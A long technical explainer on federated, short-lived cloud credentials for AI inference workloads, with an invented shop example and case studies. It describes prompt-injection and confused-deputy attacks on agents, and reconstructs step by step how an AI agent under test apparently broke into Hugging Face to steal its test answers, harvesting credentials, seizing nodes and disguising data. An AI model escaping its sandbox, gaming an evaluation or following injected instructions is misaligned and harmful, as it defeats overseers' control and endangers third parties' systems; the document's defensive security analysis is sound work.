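# Keeping cloud credentials away from AI model reasoning: federated, short-lived access for inference workloads

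## Inference workloads, cloud identities and short-lived credentials

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as starting a refund, as well as words. An *inference workload* is the software that runs the model, or calls a hosted one, to answer requests. The term also covers the agent code around the model. Much of what an agent acts on, such as files, database tables and message queues, is in a company's cloud account. The cloud allows access to these only if the caller has a credential, which is data that proves who is calling.

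Some part of the workload has to present a credential, and the risk depends heavily on which part. The model reads text from strangers, such as emails, web pages and uploaded documents. Whoever writes that text can plant instructions in it to steer the model, an attack called prompt injection. If the model can reach a credential, the stranger effectively can too. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for giving agents hardware-held keys, describes what agents get today as "ambient, exportable, broadly scoped bearer secrets". A program gets an ambient secret merely by running in a particular environment. A survey, *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), likewise finds that agent software still handles secrets ad hoc. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared API keys, which are fixed secret strings that a program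 sends with its requests. The paper repeats that figure from another source, so it suggests that the practice is common but doesn't reliably measure how common.

The remedy is to remove all credentials from the agent. The workload proves its identity, a policy outside the model allows or denies each action the model proposes, and only an allowed action leads to a short-lived credential.

### One tool call from start to finish

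Take an invented online shop. A customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked, and she attaches a photo. The shop's agent has a tool for reading attachments, a tool being a function that the developers have described to the model. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, divides such an exchange into five steps. With the cloud added, they run like this:

1. The agent code sends the model the customer's message and the descriptions of the available tools.
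2. The model returns a tool call, which is structured text containing a tool's name and its arguments. In this case the text names the attachment reader and gives the ticket number.
3. The *tool executor*, an ordinary program on the shop's side, carries out the call. It turns the arguments into a request to the cloud's storage API, the interface through which programs reach stored files. This request needs a cloud credential. The cloud checks it and returns the photo.
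4. The agent code adds the photo to the conversation and sends everything to the model again.
5. The model writes a reply to the customer, or another tool call, in which case the loop continues.

The phrase "tool calling" is a little misleading. *How to do tool/function calling*, from LangChain, a software library for building agents, points out that the model only generates the arguments, and the developer decides whether to run the tool. The output of step 2 is text, which changes nothing until a program acts on it. The model therefore never needs a credential, and could do little with one except repeat it in its output.

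If an outside company hosts the model, however, the agent code has to authenticate to that company in step 1. That credential is used to bill for model time and gives no access to the shop's files. It too belongs in the program, not in the prompt.

OpenAI also advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that their code already has. If the code knows the order number, for example, the code and not the model should supply it to the refund function. A credential is probably the clearest example of such a value. According to the same guide, tool descriptions go into the model's system message (the standing instructions at the top of its input), and tool outputs go back into the conversation. The model can therefore read a key accidentally included in either place.

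In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) review 89 sources. Their definition of a tool invocation includes any model-mediated request that makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit something, even a seemingly harmless request to read a photo. They argue for deciding permission at each such request instead of granting a broad credential at the start.

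### Pods, nodes and the machine's own credentials

The shop runs its agents on Kubernetes, a system for running containers, which are programs packaged with the files they need. The smallest unit Kubernetes deploys is a *pod*, a group of one or more containers that share a network address and can share storage volumes (Kubernetes documentation, *Pods*). Pods run on virtual or physical machines called *nodes* (Kubernetes documentation, *Nodes*). An *agent session* is one run of an agent on one task for one user. Many sessions may share a pod, and the agent code must then keep them apart, because Kubernetes manages pods and containers, not individual sessions.

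A *principal* is an identity that a cloud provider grants permissions to and records in its logs. The cloud provider Oracle lists users, groups of users, machines, groups of machines and cloud services as possible principals, but not agent sessions. Surapani and colleagues use the word more widely, for anyone or anything in the chain from human user to tool endpoint whose authority or accountability bears on a call. A *role* is an identity that has a fixed set of permissions and does not belong to any one person. *IAM identities and credentials*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes a role as open to anyone who needs it, though in practice an administrator also defines who may take it on.

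A *long-lived key* is a reusable secret that stays valid until someone replaces or revokes it. The access keys that AWS issues to individual users are an example, because they never expire on their own. A *short-lived credential* expires automatically. On AWS, it lasts from a few minutes to several hours, after which AWS rejects any request that uses it. AWS strongly recommends short-lived credentials, partly because they remove the need to embed a long-lived secret in an application.

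Programs without a long-lived credential commonly get a short-lived one through the machine they run on. Cloud machines can reach a *metadata service*, a local address (169.254.169.254 on both AWS and Oracle) that provides the machine's temporary credentials. AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata* describes the exchange. A program on the machine requests the credentials of the machine's role and receives a key identifier, a secret key, a session token and an expiry time. New credentials appear at least five minutes before the old ones expire. AWS's programming libraries do all this automatically, so a developer can use the machine's role without seeing the exchange.

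Oracle calls this kind of identity an *instance principal*, where an instance is a machine that the customer rents. According to Oracle's *Calling Services from an Instance*, each instance authenticates with certificates that Oracle installs and rotates several times a day. An administrator uses a matching rule to gather instances into a "dynamic group" and grants permissions to the group. The AWS equivalent is a role that an administrator attaches to the machine. According to AWS's *IAM roles for Amazon EC2*, a machine can have only one role, but any number of machines can share it.

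This solves the hard problem of safely distributing secrets to a changing set of machines. It also means that the permissions belong to the machine. Oracle warns that anyone who can log in to an instance automatically inherits its privileges, and that every user on the instance can read its certificates. A pod is in much the same position if its network traffic can reach the node's metadata service. An *inherited credential* is one that a process can obtain merely because of where it runs.

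Short-lived credentials do not solve this problem, because a process still running on the machine can fetch a new credential when the old one expires. Expiry only disables copies that someone has taken elsewhere.

### Possession, identity and permission

A bearer token works like a cinema ticket in that anyone who has it can use it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard on bearer tokens, specifies that the holder does not have to prove possession of a cryptographic key.

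AWS credentials are not bearer tokens in this strict sense, because the caller uses the secret key to sign each request. But signing gives little protection once all the values have leaked. AWS notes that a call from outside the machine needs only the access key, the secret key and the session token, so anyone who copies all three can sign requests from elsewhere unless some further restriction prevents it. AWS credentials therefore count as bearer credentials in decisions about what an agent may hold. Surapani and colleagues point out that a service receiving a fixed API key cannot determine whether the call came from the intended agent, a compromised agent or an injected instruction.

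When a request arrives, AWS checks whether the principal has proved its identity (*authentication*) and whether it has permission to take the requested action (*authorization*). A request can pass both checks and still be harmful. Suppose a stranger emails the shop's agent and persuades it to refund an order that nobody returned. The request comes from the shop's own pod, whose role is allowed to write to the refund queue, so AWS has no reason to refuse it.

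The problem is that the cloud authenticated the software but had no information about its task. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish several identities that are often confused: the trained model, the configured agent, the running workload, and the authority a person has delegated. They write that workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content". It shows that a request comes from a trusted process but doesn't guarantee what that process will do next. Whether this customer is owed a refund depends on facts about the session, which an ordinary storage or queue request does not carry.

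The company's own software, which has those facts, therefore has to perform a second authorization earlier, rather than leaving it to the model. Surapani and colleagues treat models as "unreliable authorization subjects" whose output should inform the decision but never determine it. They also separate a workload's start-up identity from its authority to act, which they would issue only after checking the user, the policy and the requested call. Otherwise, the start-up credential alone would authorize any call the workload makes.

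### Four parts and what each may hold

The target design divides the work among four parts. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) defines one of them, the *policy decision point*, as the central service that permits or denies a request. It uses a separate term, *enforcement point*, for the component that intercepts the request and applies the decision. After a request is allowed, the *credential broker* obtains a credential and either delivers it to the tool executor or applies it to the request itself.

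| Part | Information it receives | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Model with its agent code | The conversation, tool descriptions and tool outputs | A session identifier, and no cloud credential |
| Policy decision point | The proposed call with its arguments, and the session, user and task behind it | The policy rules, and no cloud credential |
| Credential broker | The allow decision and the tool it covers | A signed token that identifies the workload, and short-lived credentials |
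| Tool executor | The approved call | A short-lived credential for that one tool, or none if the broker applies it |

In the cracked kettle example, the agent code submits the model's proposed call to the decision point, which checks, among other things, that the ticket belongs to this session, and allows the call. The broker then exchanges the workload's signed token at the cloud's token service for a credential with a *tool role*, which carries only the permissions one tool needs. The executor fetches the photo and returns only that. If the decision point had denied the call, the broker would not have requested a credential, so there would be none to steal. The broker and the executor enforce the decision.

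*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes a working system similar to this one. The agent refers to secrets by placeholder names, and a gateway on a separate host fills in the real values only after it has authorized the call. The separate host matters because an attacker who compromises the agent's process also compromises any permission check running inside it. Two containers in one pod are weakly isolated for a similar reason, because they share a network address and perhaps a disk.

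Kodathala's gateway makes the policy decisions, holds the secrets and optionally forwards calls, all on one trusted host. He concedes that an attacker who fully controls that host defeats the design. Splitting these jobs means that a flaw in the policy software does not by itself expose credentials, and that a flaw in an executor exposes one tool's credential. It also adds network traffic and more components that can fail, so the single gateway may well be the better choice for a handful of agents.

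One of his tests shows how either version can fail. He connected two agent runtimes to the gateway but left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The model performed the sensitive action through those tools, and the gateway never received a request. He offers several remedies and ranks the broker as the strongest, arguing that a stray tool can't reach any secrets if the agent's host holds no long-lived credentials. In a cloud, the agent must also be unable to reach the machine's metadata address, because that address provides short-lived credentials to a machine with a role even if nobody ever stored a key on it.

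The arrangement also does not stop the model from following injected instructions. Kodathala states that when such an instruction runs under the current user's own authority, only the limits on that user's arguments and call rates restrict it.

### The invented shop's fleet

The shop, still invented, runs 400 agent sessions at once, in 40 pods on 20 nodes. That makes ten sessions to a pod and two pods to a node. Each session makes six tool calls a minute. The sessions are of three kinds:

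| Kind of session | Number | Reads attachments in object storage | Queries the order table | Writes to the refund queue | Tool calls a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket readers | 200 | Yes | No | No | 1,200 |
| Order analysts | 160 | Yes | Yes | No | 960 |
| Refund agents | 40 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 240 |
| All | 400 | 400 sessions | 200 sessions | 40 sessions | 2,400 |

The fleet makes 40 tool calls a second. Each pod makes 60 a minute and each node 120. Each of the three tools needs its own tool role, one for the attachments, one for the order table and one for the refund queue.

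At first the shop has none of this separation. New sessions start in whichever pod has room, so a refund agent may share a pod with nine ticket readers, and every pod uses the role of its node. That role has to cover all three tools so that refund agents can work in any pod, which gives 360 sessions access to a refund queue they don't need. The sessions could be sorted by kind into 20 pods of ticket readers, 16 of order analysts and 4 of refund agents, but their access would stay the same as long as all the pods use the same node role.

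## Why an inference pod should not hold a long-lived cloud key

The shop's node role is too broad, but its credentials expire. Many pods also contain a secret with no expiry date. Suppose the shop keeps its order table in a second AWS account, which the node role can't reach. A developer creates an access key for that account and adds it to the settings of all 40 agent pods, which serve 400 sessions. A thief who steals the key from any one pod can use it from anywhere until someone at the shop revokes it.

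### How a key gets out of a pod

An ordinary error can leak a password without any attacker, as when a database query fails and the error message contains the full connection details. The tool executor returns the error to the agent code, which adds it to the conversation. The password is then in the input of every later model call in that session, and in the logs if the operator records prompts. People who can't log in to the pod can often read its logs. The password may also end up in the agent's memory, if it saves notes for later sessions. If an outside company hosts the model, that company receives the password too.

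Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, faced this risk in July 2026, when it used language models to analyze intrusion logs that referred to stolen credentials. Hosted models had blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands, so the company ran an open model on its own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists as a second benefit that none of those credentials left the company's environment.

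Other leaks happen because of where the developer put the key. Environment variables are named settings that a program receives when it starts, and developers have long used them to pass in secrets. *Every credential was a read*, by Delinea, which sells access-management software, points out that environment variables have no access control, no record of who read them, no expiry and no means of revocation. A key is therefore compromised as soon as the wrong person can read it, whether or not anyone can show that it was taken.

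Moving the key into a Kubernetes Secret, the cluster's built-in object for sensitive values, gives only limited protection, even if stored Secrets are encrypted. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, an analysis on an independent security blog, explains that encryption protects against someone who steals the disk, but the cluster decrypts a Secret for any caller with permission to read it. Once a pod has the Secret as a file, anyone who controls the node can read that file without sending a request that the cluster would log.

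Programs that serve models or prepare data routinely handle files from outsiders, and a flaw that lets an outsider read a file or run a command exposes whatever the program can read. In *Breached in 86 seconds*, Microsoft security researchers Sharma and Sedai (2026) cite a flaw that let LangChain's core library rebuild an attacker's input as a trusted object. They also found that almost every production pipeline they analyzed loads model files without scanning them, even though some common model formats can run code when opened.

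The hostile code can also arrive as a dependency, a third-party package that the developers' software needs. Sharma and Sedai reconstructed one such case from the records of Microsoft's managed Kubernetes service. Within 86 seconds of a malicious package entering a running inference pod, the pod's identity credentials had left the cluster, and the attacker didn't have to break out of the container to get them.

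Neither step looked unusual. Machine-learning clusters install packages in running pods thousands of times a day, so security teams have learned to ignore it. The next step was a request to the metadata service, which legitimate pods also make. The researchers add that one compromised inference pod can yield cluster tokens, credentials for the build system and access to the Azure account. The 86 seconds come from a single case and may not be typical. Even so, relying on a person to notice the theft and revoke the key in time looks hopeless at that speed.

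### The confused deputy problem

An attacker can also exploit a key without obtaining it. In the *confused deputy problem*, someone who lacks permission to do something gets a program that has permission to do it for them. The programmer Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, using the example of a compiler that could write to a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. The directory also held the billing records. A user with no access to those records told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

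An agent is easy to confuse in this way because its language model receives its developers' instructions and a stranger's email as text in one input, with no reliable boundary between them. Hardy's compiler was confused even though it received its permissions and the user's file name separately.

In the shop, a customer might attach a document with a hidden instruction to look up another person's order and include the delivery address in the reply. An order analyst that follows the instruction queries the table with the shop's key. As with the undeserved refund earlier, AWS allows the request because the key permits it. Searching the logs for a leaked key would find nothing, since the key was never leaked.

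Storing the key more securely doesn't help here. trackr.live describes the extreme case of a signing key that a cloud service holds and never releases. If a pod may ask the service to sign anything, an intruder in the pod can get valid signatures on any message. The blog proposes putting a separate program in front of the key to check the claims in each message before requesting a signature. The policy decision point does the equivalent for tool calls.

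Removing the key from the pod is still worthwhile, because a confused deputy is a narrower danger than a stolen key. An attacker who manipulates the agent can act only through its tools, one request at a time, while the agent is running. Someone who copies the key can use all its permissions from any machine, even when the pod is off.

### The Hugging Face intrusion as a credential case

In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's production systems, apparently to steal the answers to its test. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs how the agent got in and moved from system to system. It moved mostly by finding and using credentials.

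The first credentials were in a worker pod that processed datasets uploaded by outsiders. According to the timeline's summary, reprinted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, a flaw in the data-loading software returned the contents of local files, including the secrets and tokens in the pod's environment. The loader was itself a confused deputy, because it had permission to read the files and the agent, which did not, supplied a dataset that made the loader read them. According to Delinea, the environment included AWS keys and a fixed database password. The agent had not yet run any code in the pod.

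Once it could run code there, the agent requested the node's credentials from the metadata service. According to trackr.live, it then used those credentials to authenticate to the cluster's control interface as the node itself. It requested tokens for a storage driver, a system component that had permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster. The cluster issued the tokens, each valid for 24 hours. The agent used them to create pods with full access to the underlying machines, and it took control of 11 nodes. It could then read the cluster's stored secrets.

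Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), a summary of the incident, gives the times of the main steps:

| Time (UTC) | What the agent used | What it gained |
|---|---|---|
| July 11, 17:33 | Temporary cloud credentials, from outside addresses | A list of networks, clusters and registries |
| 19:53 | Pods with full access to their machines | Control of nodes |
| 19:59 | The fixed database password from the worker pod | Access to an internal database |
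| 20:23 | Access to the cluster's secrets | One object containing 136 production keys |
| 21:23 | A private-network key | A place for the compromised node on the company's network |
| 22:43 | A shared connector credential | Administrator rights across the environment |
| July 12, 01:03 to 04:38 | The private-network key again | Places on the network for the agent's own sandboxes |

The private-network key was one of the 136. Hugging Face used it to add automated-testing machines to its private network, which ran on Tailscale's product. The key was reusable, so it could admit any number of machines, and the agent enrolled 181 nodes with it. Most were not Hugging Face's own computers. Intelliway describes sandboxes that joined with a random name and a new address each time. Tailscale found no flaw in its product, which had admitted the holder of a valid key as designed.

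A shorter lifetime would probably have mattered for this key. The agent opened the object containing the key, first used the key an hour later, and was still enrolling machines with it more than eight hours after opening the object. A copy that expired after 15 minutes would have been useless by the time the agent tried it, although an agent still inside the cluster might have found a way to get another.

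The connector credential had a different fault. Hugging Face used a single credential for an internal service that connected to several clusters, and that credential had the highest level of permission in each. According to trackr.live, the company found that the agent became administrator of two clusters within one second. No practical expiry time is short enough to prevent that, but a separate credential for each cluster would have limited the agent to one cluster at a time.

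The node's credentials were already temporary, and the storage driver's tokens lasted a day. But the agent also copied a private key that Hugging Face's systems used to sign identity tokens, and used it to make its own short-lived tokens. trackr.live notes that a stolen signing key doesn't expire and that tokens made with it leave no record at the service that normally issues them. Short-lived tokens therefore depend on a long-lived secret, which must be out of the workload's reach.

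The agent could have done much more damage with its access than it did. According to the summary that Schneier reprints, the only customer content it accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to its test. An intruder who wanted to sell data or sabotage models would have had the same keys.

In its first disclosure, on July 16, Hugging Face said it had revoked and replaced the affected credentials and rebuilt the compromised nodes. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) lists the later repairs. Hugging Face blocked the metadata service for all pods, so that code in a pod could no longer easily obtain the node's credentials. It replaced keys even in clusters the agent hadn't entered, and moved to workload identity where it hadn't already. It also gave each cluster its own connector credential and built tools to flag tokens used from unexpected places.

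The list is evidence of what the company thought had gone wrong, but nobody has tested the repairs by repeating the attack. It does suggest that no single repair would have been enough, because the database password would still have been in the worker's environment if only the metadata service had been blocked, and the agent could still have taken on the node's identity if only the password had been removed.

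Tailscale says that keeping so many long-lived keys readable in one place is still normal practice. Systems that issue temporary credentials exist, but they take a lot of work to set up and maintain, so companies put it off. Tailscale also claims that a proxy that inserts credentials into requests would have prevented the agent from reading the 136 keys. The idea is sound, but Tailscale sells such a proxy and so has an interest in making the claim.

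### LiteLLM and the keys in a model gateway

LiteLLM is an open-source library that gives programs one interface to many companies' models. Organizations also run it as a *model gateway*, a shared server that forwards all their model calls. Agent pods then no longer need a key for each model company, but the gateway holds all those keys, along with any cloud credentials on its machine.

On March 24, 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public repository of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) identifies them as versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. They were available for about 40 minutes, from 10:39 UTC until PyPI quarantined them. In a follow-up, the maintainers report that they and PyPI had deleted both versions by 16:00 and that a check of the last 20 versions found no sign of earlier tampering.

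The security company Trend Micro reports that the code stole cloud credentials, Kubernetes secrets and SSH keys, which give access to remote machines. The software developer Willison (2026) lists files that it searched for, including a database password file and the histories of commands typed into shells and database programs. Such histories often contain passwords, though few developers would think of them as places where they store any. These lists show what the code was looking for, but not how many working keys it took.

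The attack itself may have begun with a stolen credential. The maintainers believe the attack came through Trivy, a security scanner used in their automated build process. Willison thinks the Trivy compromise probably gave the attackers the credentials for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI. If so, the attackers used a secret from one company's build system to put code that steals secrets on the machines of anyone who installed the new version in those 40 minutes.

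The malware was discovered partly by luck. According to Trend Micro, a bug made it start an endless chain of processes that crashed the host machine. Without that bug, it could have collected keys for longer.

Users of the official gateway image were unaffected because the image specifies exact package versions and so didn't pick up the new release. Pinning versions makes theft less likely, but it doesn't stop someone from using a key they have already stolen. Trend Micro told everyone who had updated on or after that day to assume their keys had been stolen and to replace them. A gateway with keys to a dozen services needs a dozen replacements, each of which may interrupt whatever depends on the key.

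The credential broker in the target design also concentrates access, so the LiteLLM case applies to it too. It is safer only if a thief would find little there worth copying. That is true at any given moment if the broker obtains each credential only after an allow decision, for one tool and for a few minutes. If it kept the shop's fixed keys in its environment, it would carry the same risk as a model gateway.

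### What the leak counts measure

GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, scans public commits (saved sets of code changes) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28,649,024 new secrets in commits from 2025, a record and 34% more than in 2024.

The total reached a record because people published far more code. GitGuardian also reports that public commits grew by 42.7%, to 1.94 billion. Dividing secrets by commits gives about 1.48 secrets per hundred commits in 2025, down slightly from roughly 1.57 the year before.

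Secrets for AI services are an exception, growing much faster than commits. The company found 1,275,105 of them, up 81%, though they still make up less than 5% of the total. A summary of the report on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, adds that commits made with the coding agent Claude Code leaked secrets at a rate of 3.2%, about double the baseline. This doesn't prove that the agent causes the leaks, because people who use it may be writing more software that needs keys.

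None of these figures measures theft from inference pods. GitGuardian counts secrets in public source code, and it has a commercial interest in large numbers. Its finding on revocation may be more useful here. According to the daily.dev summary, 64% of the valid secrets that leaked in 2022 were still unrevoked in 2026, so a long-lived key can evidently remain valid for years after it becomes public.

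Automated attackers already use leftover credentials. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026) relays OpenAI's account that in July its models also found and used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services. The models used one account to relay outgoing traffic and another for storage, and only read from the remaining two.

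### How long a stolen credential stays useful

Suppose the shop replaces its order-table key every 90 days, and the old key stops working at that moment. A thief who copies the key just after a replacement has 90 days to use it, and one who copies it just before the next has almost none. If every moment is equally likely, the average is half the lifetime:

average remaining life = lifetime ÷ 2

For the 90-day key this gives 45 days. For a credential that lasts 15 minutes it gives 7.5 minutes, which is 8,640 times less.

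The first figure is higher in practice because real schedules are irregular. Suppose the shop is meant to replace the key every 90 days but alternates between intervals of 30 and 150 days, which still average 90. A theft at a random time is five times as likely to fall in a long interval as in a short one. The thief can then use the key for 75 days on average, compared with 15 in a short interval, so the overall average is 65 days. If nobody ever replaces the key, no average can be calculated because rotation never ends the thief's access.

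The second figure is a little optimistic too. Programs usually renew a credential before it expires to avoid interrupting their work. If a pod renews with five minutes to go, its current credential has between 5 and 15 minutes left, and a thief gets 10 minutes on average.

Automated intruders can do harm in that time. A script that wrote one false refund to the shop's queue every second would write 450 in 7.5 minutes. In 45 days it would write almost 3.9 million, though someone would probably notice before then. A short lifetime greatly reduces the loss but does not prevent it, so the credential's permissions also matter.

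### An intruder who stays in the pod

The calculation assumes that the thief copies a credential once and leaves. An intruder who stays in the pod can keep fetching new ones, and the period of exposure is then:

exposure = length of the intrusion + remaining life of the last credential

The agent spent roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face's infrastructure. Over that time, an intruder in a pod with 15-minute credentials could collect about 240 of them in succession. The formula applies to the 90-day key as well, since an intruder who is still present can simply read the replacement:

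| | 90-day key | 15-minute credential |
|---|---|---|
| One theft at a random moment | 45 days | 7.5 minutes |
| An intruder who stays for 2.5 days | 47.5 days | 2.5 days and 7.5 minutes |

The objection is therefore correct, and it removes most of the advantage. The short-lived credential reduces exposure by a factor of 8,640 after a single theft, but only by a factor of about 19 when the intruder stays. Nearly all of the remaining exposure is the intrusion itself, which expiry does not shorten. Hugging Face's monitoring connected the signs of the attack, but according to ZenML it rated them too low to alert the staff on call, which delayed the company's response.

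Short-lived credentials expire even if the defenders don't know that an intruder took them. With long-lived keys, the defenders have to identify every stolen one or replace them all. ZenML reports that investigators at Hugging Face recovered about four times as many secrets after decoding data that the agent had disguised as they had found at first. A company that revoked only the keys on its first list would have left most of the recovered secrets working.

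This works only if the intruder is gone. According to trackr.live, the agent's pods on the 11 nodes restarted automatically, so deleting them would not have been enough. It also fails if the intruder has taken a signing key, because they can keep issuing new credentials and the formula depends on there being a last one.

The length of the intrusion matters less if the pod can't obtain much, which is why the target design blocks the metadata service. A broker that acts only on an allow decision gives the intruder nothing for a request outside the policy, however long the intrusion lasts. The intruder can still propose calls that the policy permits, such as reading an attachment that belongs to the current session, and the broker will grant them.

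## Exchanging a pod's identity for a short-lived credential

A pod without a stored key still has to prove its identity to the cloud. In *workload identity federation*, a cloud accepts a signed identity token from an outside issuer and returns its own short-lived credential. The issuer is usually the Kubernetes cluster, which already keeps a record of the pods it runs. The cloud service that makes the exchange is the *token service*.

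Inside the cluster, a pod's identity is its *service account*, a named account that Kubernetes attaches to pods. Suppose the shop runs its credential broker in separate pods under a service account named `broker`, while the 40 agent pods use one named `agent`. Both service accounts belong to the namespace `shop`, a named division of the cluster. The broker needs the tool role that can read attachments.

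### The exchange, step by step

An administrator prepares the cloud once, by registering the cluster as a trusted issuer and attaching a *trust rule* to the tool role. The rule specifies which tokens can obtain the role. Deochake, Murphy and Gearheart (2025), in *A Multi-Cloud Framework for Zero-Trust Workload Authentication*, divide what happens afterwards into five steps. For the shop's broker they run like this:

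1. When the pod starts, the kubelet, a Kubernetes program on every node, requests a token for it from the cluster's API server. The pod's configuration specifies the token's recipient and lifetime. The API server signs the token with a private key that never enters the pod, and the kubelet writes the token to a file in the pod.
2. The broker reads the file and sends the token to the token service, along with the name of the role it wants.
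3. The token service finds the issuer in its list and fetches the issuer's public keys, or uses a recent copy. It checks the signature with the key that the token's header identifies, then checks the issuer, recipient, subject and expiry against the trust rule.
4. If everything matches, it returns a credential with an expiry time.
5. The broker uses the credential to fetch the photo, and repeats the exchange when it needs another.

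The token is a JSON Web Token (JWT), the format used by the OpenID Connect identity standard. It has a header, a set of fields called claims, and a signature. The signature prevents changes, but the claims aren't encrypted, so anyone with the token can read them. OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for Kubernetes* recommends decoding a token before setting up the rule, because most configuration errors are visible in its claims. It also warns against pasting a production token into someone else's website to decode it.

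Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one. Anthropic's *WIF reference*, which documents federation for its Claude models, lists the signing methods Anthropic accepts. Anthropic rejects unsigned tokens and methods that use one shared secret to both make and check signatures. With a shared secret, any service that can check a token could also forge one.

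An issuer on the public internet publishes its keys at a standard address. Many clusters are private, so an administrator uploads their public keys by hand, and has to upload a new one whenever the cluster changes its signing key. Otherwise, the token service rejects every token signed with the new key. For self-hosted clusters, OpenAI accepts only uploaded keys.

### The broker's token and its trust rule

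The broker's decoded token might look like this. The issuer is a made-up name, but a real one would be a full web address.

```json
{
  "iss": "cluster.shop.example",
  "sub": "system:serviceaccount:shop:broker",
  "aud": ["sts.amazonaws.com"],
  "iat": 1791367200,
  "exp": 1791370800,
  "kubernetes.io": {
    "namespace": "shop",
    "pod": { "name": "broker-7d4f" },
    "serviceaccount": { "name": "broker", "uid": "b3c1" }
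  }
}
```

The conditions in the role's trust rule follow the form that AWS gives for its own Kubernetes service:

```json
"StringEquals": {
  "cluster.shop.example:sub": "system:serviceaccount:shop:broker",
  "cluster.shop.example:aud": "sts.amazonaws.com"
}
```

| Claim | Meaning | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The issuer, which is the shop's cluster | It must match an issuer that the shop has registered and that the rule names |
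| `sub` | The subject, made up of the namespace and service account | It must equal the value in the rule |
| `aud` | The audience, meaning the intended recipient | It must include AWS's token service |
| `iat` and `exp` | Issue and expiry times, here 10:00 and 11:00 UTC on October 7, 2026 | The token must not have expired |
| `kubernetes.io` | The pod and further details of the service account | None in this rule |

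Anthropic compares the issuer character by character, including any trailing slash, whereas OpenAI ignores a trailing slash, according to its *Workload identity federation*.

The rule leaves out the pod's name because Kubernetes gives replacement pods new names. It therefore accepts any pod that runs under the `broker` service account. Anyone who can create pods in the `shop` namespace can usually select that service account in a pod's configuration and receive a genuine token. The intruder at Hugging Face gained permission to create pods anywhere in a cluster, which would have been enough to pass this check. OpenAI warns of a related risk from administrators who can create service accounts in their own namespaces, and advises treating control of a namespace as part of the security model.

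### How a loose rule admits the wrong pod

A wildcard in the subject is tempting, because it saves writing a new rule for each service account. On AWS, the administrator has to replace `StringEquals` with `StringLike` for the asterisk to work as a wildcard. Anthropic and OpenAI both accept an asterisk at the end of a value. The position of the asterisk decides who else gets the role:

| Subject in the rule | Who else can obtain the broker's role |
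|---|---|
| `system:serviceaccount:shop:broker` | No other service account |
| `system:serviceaccount:shop:broker*` | A test account named `broker-debug` |
| `system:serviceaccount:shop:*` | The 40 agent pods |
| `system:serviceaccount:shop*` | Every service account in a namespace named `shop-test` |

The third rule defeats the design because it lets an agent pod send its own token to AWS and receive the tool role without going through the policy decision point or the broker. An attacker who can run code in the pod can do the same. The fourth rule is easy to write by accident, since it differs from the third by one colon, and it may give any developer with a test namespace access to production data.

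A missing audience check is harder to notice. Suppose the shop also has a logging service that identifies its callers by their pod tokens. The broker sends it a token with the audience `shop-logs`. An intruder in the logging pod copies the token and forwards it to a cloud's token service. The signature is genuine, the subject is `broker`, and the token hasn't expired. Only the audience shows that the broker meant the token for the logging service. If the token service doesn't check the audience, the intruder gets the broker's role.

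As a second safeguard, AWS has an administrator register a list of acceptable audiences for each issuer. If that list contains only AWS's token service, AWS rejects the forwarded token even when the role's own rule doesn't check the audience. Claude's rules can omit the audience if they include some other condition, but a tutorial from Defakto, which sells workload identities, recommends setting one.

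Checking only the audience would be worse, because the pod's own configuration sets the audience, so any pod in the cluster can ask for a token addressed to AWS. Anthropic refuses to save a rule that checks only the audience because it could accept every token from the issuer.

### What each cloud trusts and returns

Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, EKS, has two ways to give a pod an AWS role. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Deep dive into the new Amazon EKS Pod Identity feature* (2023), before either existed, teams wrote keys into the cluster or let pods use the node's role, and both practices were highly dangerous.

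*IAM roles for service accounts* is the exchange described above. AWS's *Diving into IAM Roles for Service Accounts* explains that a program in the cluster adds the extra token when a pod starts. AWS's programming library in the pod then makes the exchange, so developers rarely have to write the code for it themselves.

*Pod Identity* moves the exchange out of the pod. According to AWS's *Understand how EKS Pod Identity works*, an agent on each node (an ordinary background program with no language model in it) sends the pod's token to AWS, collects the credential and passes it to the library in the pod. The role trusts a single AWS service instead of having to trust each cluster separately, and a record called an *association* links the role to a cluster, a namespace and a service account.

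A basic trust policy for a Pod Identity role doesn't identify any pod, so a reviewer has to read the role's associations as well. Permission to create associations also becomes sensitive.

The choice matters for the shop's broker, which needs three tool roles. With IAM roles for service accounts, the broker names one of those roles in each exchange. AWS's *Session policies for Amazon EKS Pod Identity* states that a service account can have only one role under Pod Identity. The shop would then need either a separate broker, with its own service account, for each tool, or an initial role that can only assume the other three.

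The other large clouds have similar arrangements:

| Mechanism | What the cloud trusts | Where an administrator names the pod's identity | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, IAM roles for service accounts | The cluster's issuer | The role's trust policy | Temporary keys for the role |
| AWS, Pod Identity | An AWS service that acts for all the clusters | The association | Temporary keys for the role, with the pod's name in the session name |
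| Google Cloud | The cluster's issuer, in a "workload identity pool" | Conditions on the pool and Google's access policies | A Google access token |
| Microsoft Entra | The cluster's issuer | A "federated credential" on an application or managed identity | An Entra access token |
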